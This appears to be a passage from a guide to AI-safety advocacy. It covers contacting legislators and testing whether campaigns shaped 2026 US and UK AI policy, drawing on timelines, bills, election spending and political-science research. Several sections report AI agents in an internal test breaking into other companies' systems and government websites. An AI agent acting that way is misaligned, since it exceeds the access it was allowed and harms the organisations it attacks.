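6. In the meeting, explain the risk without jargon, show who else is worried about it and repeat the request. Listen to the objections and write them down afterwards. Before leaving, ask whether a colleague might also be interested.
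7. Send a thank-you note with anything you promised, then check the public record to see whether the representative acted.

A British constituent could start with an email like this: "I live in your constituency, at the address below, and I look after computer systems for a hospital. In July, AI agents in a company's internal test broke into another company's systems. Some people building AI believe future systems could escape human control completely and cause human extinction. Ministers say they could order an organisation to isolate a dangerous AI model. Please would you ask them, in a written question, which UK data centres that power does not cover? I would be glad to discuss this for ten minutes at one of your surgeries."

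The email mentions extinction, but an MP who doubts that risk can still ask the question. The question is about facts that ministers either have or don't have, so a vague reply is easier to spot. The constituent can send such a reply back to the MP and suggest a narrower question, such as whether the power covers one named data centre nearby.

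## Judging whether a campaign changed policy

If an MP asks a question in almost the same words a constituent suggested a week earlier, the constituent probably prompted it. It is much harder to tell whether a whole campaign changed a government's policy, because many other things happen at the same time. Between July and November 2026, AI agents broke into several companies' systems, a researcher's resignation went viral and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. In the same months, politicians in Washington and London proposed measures similar to those campaigners had wanted for years.

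### How to test a claim of influence

A campaign influenced a decision if officials would otherwise have decided differently or later. Nobody can observe that alternative, so investigators look for evidence that would be likely if the campaign had mattered and unlikely if it had not.

The order of events can quickly rule out a claim about what led to a policy. Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) traces the bill to a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June, so the bill didn't originate with the attack, though the attack may have won it more support.

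Shared wording between a campaign's draft and an official text is stronger evidence if the wording is unusual. Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% chance that a campaign influenced a bill, or odds of 1 to 4. A distinctive clause from the campaign's draft might appear in 60% of the bills it influenced and 5% of other bills, while a common phrase such as "binding regulation" might appear in 60% and 50%. With these invented figures, finding each one changes the odds as follows:

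- distinctive clause: 1/4 × (60% ÷ 5%) = 3, or a 75% chance of influence
- common phrase: 1/4 × (60% ÷ 50%) = 0.3, or a 23% chance

Decision-makers' accounts of what influenced them are useful, but their public explanations are biased. A politician looks more independent when attributing a decision to a cyberattack than when crediting a lobby group. Private emails, early drafts and interviews with staff are more reliable.

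*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) describes a case that passes several of these tests. The people behind a proposed national ban on new data centres asked Yudkowsky for an opinion, and were told that a superintelligence in another country could kill people just as easily. They later added a clause against exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. Because the clause came after the reply and addresses its objection, Yudkowsky's cautious view that the reply "plausibly" had an effect is reasonable. But export limits were already a familiar idea in Washington, and only the drafters know whether they would have added the clause anyway.

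Investigators can also compare places that had a campaign with places that did not, if both experienced the same events. Finally, they should list the other possible causes and work out what evidence they would expect to find if each were responsible. For autumn 2026, the main possible causes other than campaigning are the attack itself, warnings from company insiders, the companies' own interests and the approaching American elections.

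### From the Hugging Face attack to Burnham's call

Most of the dates below for US events come from Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* and *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion, and OpenAI admits that its agents were responsible |
| 23 July | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
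| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| About 9 September | The researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agrees |
| 13–14 September | House Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump dismiss calls for regulation |
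| 16 September | Ten House members from both parties ask their leaders to act urgently |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar release their bill |
| 29 September | Trump and the heads of AI companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| 30 November | Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI |

Coxon's warning could not have prompted the American ban bill, because Sanders and Casar had announced the bill about six days earlier. The warning could still have helped them find supporters.

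None of the federal bills had become law by early December. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Congress had no clear consensus even on which ideas a final law should include.

| Bill | What it would do | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence permanently, and pause advanced AI until a new department sets rules | Released on 23 September |
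| FRONTIER Act | Require risk plans, incident reports and outside reviews | Trahan is rewriting it, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems | Introduced on 23 July |
| Secure AI Development Act | Create a framework for testing advanced models before release, with voluntary incident reports | Introduced on 21 July |
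| Stop Rogue AI Act | Ask the standards agency NIST for ways to find and control AI agents | Announced on 9 September |

The news about the FRONTIER Act comes from Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Early reports can also make a bill seem further along than it is. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) gave 3 September as the date of introduction, but the bill still had no number 20 days later, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Campaigners should check a bill's number and history on Congress's website before reporting progress to supporters.

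### What prompted members of Congress

Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, led the letter of 16 September, which three Republicans also signed. The ten members described the attack on Hugging Face as a warning shot and asked congressional leaders to take up legislation immediately. Beyer's publicly stated reasons, according to Common Dreams, were recent cyberattacks involving AI agents and growing warnings from leaders and researchers at AI companies, and he did not mention campaign groups.

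The attack and the insiders are therefore the most likely explanation for the letter's timing. Campaigners may have influenced its content, since the signatories wanted more oversight, security and transparency, as many groups do. But Obernolte, Trahan and Ted Lieu, who all signed, already had bills of their own. Obernolte also has a graduate degree in AI and chairs the House task force on it, so he already knew the basics.

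Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who also urged Congress to act, told Saxena that large AI developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. If Congress passes only these measures, the result won't show which side persuaded it.

The Sanders–Casar bill is different because the large companies don't want it. Sanders's office justified it by citing incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and companies' unfulfilled promises to stop if their technology became unsafe. These incidents explain why the bill came out in September, but they don't fully explain why it would permanently ban superintelligence. Requiring companies to isolate their tests would be a much more obvious response to escaped agents, and campaigners had been promoting prohibition for at least a year.

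ControlAI has a more direct claim to influence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its head, Miotti, says the group had shared a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties over the preceding months. ControlAI has long wanted to restrict "precursors" to superintelligence, and Roll Call reports that the Sanders–Casar bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The wording is unusual enough that the overlap is worth investigating.

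The two proposals also differ in important ways. Miotti says ControlAI's draft would let other AI development continue, whereas Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause all advanced AI until a new federal agency has set rules. The bill's precursors, such as helping to design weapons or deceiving humans, only partly match ControlAI's examples. Miotti doesn't claim that ControlAI wrote the bill. Comparing the full texts and establishing when Sanders's and Casar's staff received ControlAI's draft would provide much better evidence than one shared word.

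Sanders also spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation, on 15 September. The speech came 12 days after the bill was announced, so it is evidence of contact with campaigners but not of why Sanders proposed the bill. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill when it came out. One of them, a DeepMind engineer, warned in a written statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times that the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe". Not all campaigners supported the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach".

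### Why company leaders called for a slowdown

Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in a post that the people building AI believed it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the post had more than 125 million views. Coxon had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any shares would have vested, and so had no stake in raising its value. This made it harder to dismiss the warning as marketing.

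Amodei's essay followed about three days later, but Coxon was probably not the only cause. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth security incident in the meantime. Amodei had also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter by AI company employees, and his essay has a similar title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. This connects the two texts, but it doesn't show that employees persuaded him, because company leaders were involved in the letter from the start.

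Protesters can point out that they had spent a year asking company heads to promise a collective pause. But in the resignation posts, which Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* reproduces in Croatian, Coxon credited incidents like the Hugging Face attack with making agreements between American companies more feasible.

A slowdown could also serve the companies' interests. It would help the leading companies stay ahead if it applied to everyone, and a voluntary promise might prevent a stricter law. Subscribers to several chatbots sued over the slowdown, alleging that it was an illegal agreement between competitors. Anthropic's later behaviour gives some support to the suspicion of self-interest. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that in October Anthropic privately circulated a bill that would override some state safety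 laws. Under the bill, the government could ask a court to block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Safety advocates criticized Anthropic's draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and the company's head of federal affairs said it would change the language on state laws and reconsider the thresholds. This is one of the clearer signs of campaign influence that autumn, because the company responded to specific objections soon after advocates raised them, although it had only promised to revise its own proposal.

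Self-interest does not explain everything the companies did. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release a new model because of safety concerns. Both decisions could lose it customers, but they came after its agents had accessed government websites, which gave OpenAI strong reasons of its own to be careful.

### Where the White House accord came from

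The accord committed companies to internal controls, a team to check them, independent outside auditors and a board committee to review the findings. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which clearly reflects the summer's incidents. The other commitments sound like corporate auditing, and the quoted passages mention neither extinction nor a limit on how capable AI may become.

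The White House was already negotiating voluntary safety standards with AI companies before the attack became public. The *Financial Times* described the talks as "advanced" on 1 July, two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The attack and Coxon's warning did not start the talks, but they may have sped up the accord or widened it.

Campaigners against data centres have a better claim to have influenced the meeting than campaigners on extinction, because Trump named public opposition as the reason for a concession. He said the executives had agreed to reduce local opposition by giving more money to schools or lowering energy costs, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On the same day, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI.

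The accord is voluntary, so it isn't an enacted rule. For a campaign that wanted outside audits, it is an endorsement by the president and the companies, and it includes the concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. It could be a setback for a campaign that wanted a ban if Congress treats it as a reason to wait.

### What changed in Britain

Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was at a "tipping point", because AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* attributes the warning to conversations with the AI Security Institute, a government research body, and with the heads of AI companies. Burnham had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind on 28 November. The government plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 group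 of major economies in 2027.

An attacker had also used AI tools to disrupt Britain's Department for Work and Pensions the week before, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026) reports that Burnham said Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

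None of these explanations mentions ControlAI, although it had briefed the prime minister's office and had a bill before Parliament. The sentence "Humans must always retain control over AI systems" resembles too many campaign slogans to identify a source. In December 2025 an article on the Labour website LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, called for Britain to lead negotiations on an international prohibition, with the AI Security Institute as the likely regulator at home. A year later Burnham wanted Britain to lead and the institute to help draw up standards, but did not propose a ban, which was the more distinctive demand.

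Campaigning may also have had an earlier, less direct effect. Rishi Sunak quoted the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* in the speech announcing the institute, which three years later wrote the letter that Burnham cited. If the statement helped to create the institute, it also contributed to Burnham's warning. This is plausible but unproven, because the only evidence that the statement helped to create the institute is Sunak's quotation.

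Comparing Britain with the United States helps a little. Both countries' leaders knew about the same attack and the same resignation, yet Burnham called for international guardrails and Trump rejected them. ControlAI has been most active in Britain, which is consistent with it having influenced policy there. But Britain also has an institute with about eight times the budget of its American equivalent, and no leading company in a race with China that its leader thinks it can win. A comparison of only two countries can't show which of these differences mattered.

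### Resistance from politicians and industry money

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson said Congress was less qualified to write rules than the people developing the technology. Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Sympathetic members, an alarming incident and worried insiders were not enough to overcome opposition from the people who controlled the agenda.

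The AI industry also spent heavily on the November elections. Its largest political network, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president and the investor Marc Andreessen. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the often-quoted figure of $125 million is what the network said it raised in the second half of 2025. The main committee's filing showed $50.3 million.

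A rival network called Public First supports stricter rules, with money from Amodei and others. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares their results:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 (85%), with two races undecided | 10 (59%) |

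Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, so its higher success rate doesn't show that its money was more effective. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, an author of the state's AI safety law. The two networks spent over $20 million on the race. Public First spent more than Leading the Future, but Bores lost. Money alone evidently did not decide the race, but other politicians may still have learned that an AI safety law can attract well-funded opponents.

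The victory also brought setbacks for Leading the Future. After OpenAI employees objected, the company's president cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million to the network. Some candidates the network supported later backed regulation. Both networks get much of their money from people in the technology industry, so a win for Public First is not simply a win for independent campaigners. Irreplaceable, the group behind October's walkouts, has since started a campaign to halt all development of the most advanced AI, at a cost of at least $1 million.

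Industry needs less influence than campaigners do, because it only has to stop a bill. From January, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so even if all the Democrats agree, they must persuade at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto from Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted, which is 11 more senators and about 31 more representatives than the Democrats will have.

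### Whether public support is enough

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), Yudkowsky argued that only an international ban, enforced by states, could prevent superintelligence from killing everyone. He argued that closing 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because the remaining researchers would reach the same result slightly later. Kuperman, who is less sure that AI will cause extinction, replied the same month in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, asking how anyone expected to get such a ban without a political movement behind it.

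Kuperman mainly argued that Congress often ignores popular policies when doing so doesn't threaten its members' seats. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, for example, but it remains illegal under federal law. Kuperman concluded that campaigners should put less effort into changing politicians' opinions and more into replacing the politicians, and promoted the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz for president.

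A commenter objected that a small chance of changing a likely winner's mind could be worth more than a tiny chance of electing an ideal candidate. The commenter compared a 10% chance that the eventual president accepts a treaty with a 1% chance of electing someone who certainly would. Kuperman answered that campaigners could do both, and that politicians would not care about AI until they saw that voters did.

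The best-known research on this question is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes to national policy, then checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle-income and affluent people and counted the major interest groups for and against it.

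Taken alone, average citizens' preferences predicted policy fairly well. But when Gilens and Page put average citizens, the affluent and interest groups into one model, the effect of average citizens' preferences almost disappeared. The estimates were 0.03 for average citizens, 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups, where 0 means no effect. The government also tended to leave policy unchanged. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

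Critics reply that average and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Omar Bashir showed in 2015 that a model like the original study's could miss real influence by average citizens, and pointed out that the original model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The affluent got their way on 53% of those and the middle group on 47%. Ordinary voters may therefore get much of what they want, but the original study gives little reason to think that their preferences cause those outcomes.

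The results might also differ for an issue voters care strongly about. Gilens and Page combined famous controversies with subjects few people followed. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argued that business lobbying works best when the public isn't paying attention. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found in 2012 that American states were more likely to follow public opinion on prominent issues, though policy matched the majority's view only about half the time overall.

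AI became much more prominent in 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, so the result can't show how many voters were thinking about electricity bills and how many about extinction. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes candidates who won partly by campaigning against data centres, but it also describes a strong national swing to the Democrats, which would have elected many of them anyway.

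Events since April support part of Kuperman's argument. Congress passed no AI safety law before the election, and Democrats promised action after winning it. Prime Minister Burnham is a partial exception, because he made the issue a priority without an imminent general election. But Kuperman's claim was about getting strict laws, and Burnham has so far announced only a cabinet committee and plans for an agreement.

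### Whether earlier campaigning prepares officials for a crisis

Many campaigners accept that a focusing event, such as the Hugging Face attack, does more to change the agenda than they can, but argue that their work determines what officials do next. The political scientist John Kingdon gave a similar account of policy change in the 1980s, in which a "window" opens briefly when a recognised problem, a ready solution and a favourable political moment come together, and people with a proposal prepared can then push it through.

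For example, the US Congress had argued for well over a decade about who should pay for oil spills. It passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months of the tanker *Exxon Valdez* running aground in Alaska in March 1989. The accident ended the deadlock, but Congress also had years of earlier bills to work from.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA written shortly before the attack became public, argues for preparing officials. It estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers had never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. It argues that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people, because one meeting rarely changes anyone's mind. CeSIA does this work, and its head acknowledges the conflict of interest.

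The best evidence for this view from autumn 2026 comes from Britain. When Coxon resigned, ControlAI already had dozens of supporters in Parliament and Alex Sobel's bill ready for them to back. Within three days, more than 70 parliamentarians appealed to Burnham. Writing a bill and finding that many supporters in three days would have been very difficult. The preparation produced a fast endorsement, but the government rejected the ban.

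A skeptic could answer that politicians would have responded to such a dramatic event anyway. The simplest way to find out is to compare lawmakers whom campaigners had briefed before 16 July with similar lawmakers whom they had not. Suppose support for a safety bill rose from 10% to 30% among briefed lawmakers and from 4% to 12% among the others. With these invented figures:

- change among briefed lawmakers: 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points
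- change among the others: 12 − 4 = 8 percentage points
- extra change associated with briefings: 20 − 8 = 12 percentage points

Equal rises in both groups would count against the preparation argument. A larger rise in the group invited first would support it, but would be strong evidence only if campaigners had chosen that group at random. OpenAI's agents also broke into a government website in Australia, so Australia could be another useful comparison if its politicians had heard much less from campaigners.

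Investigators also need to allow for changes that were already under way. CeSIA's head counted 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed loss of control or AI with human-level general abilities, up from "a handful" in early 2023, and estimated that the number was doubling every 5.5 months. That rate must describe a recent period, because growth from five members to 40 over about 41 months would mean doubling roughly every 14 months. Continuing each trend for the five months from July to December gives:

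- 40 × 2^(5 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 75 members
- 40 × 2^(5 ÷ 14) ≈ 51 members

A new count of 60 members might only reflect the earlier trend, while a count of 150 would suggest that the attack, the insiders or the election had sharply accelerated it. To identify their own contribution, campaigners would need dated records of whom they briefed, what text they sent and what each lawmaker had said beforehand. They have to keep these records before the next incident, because afterwards almost everyone will remember having already been worried.
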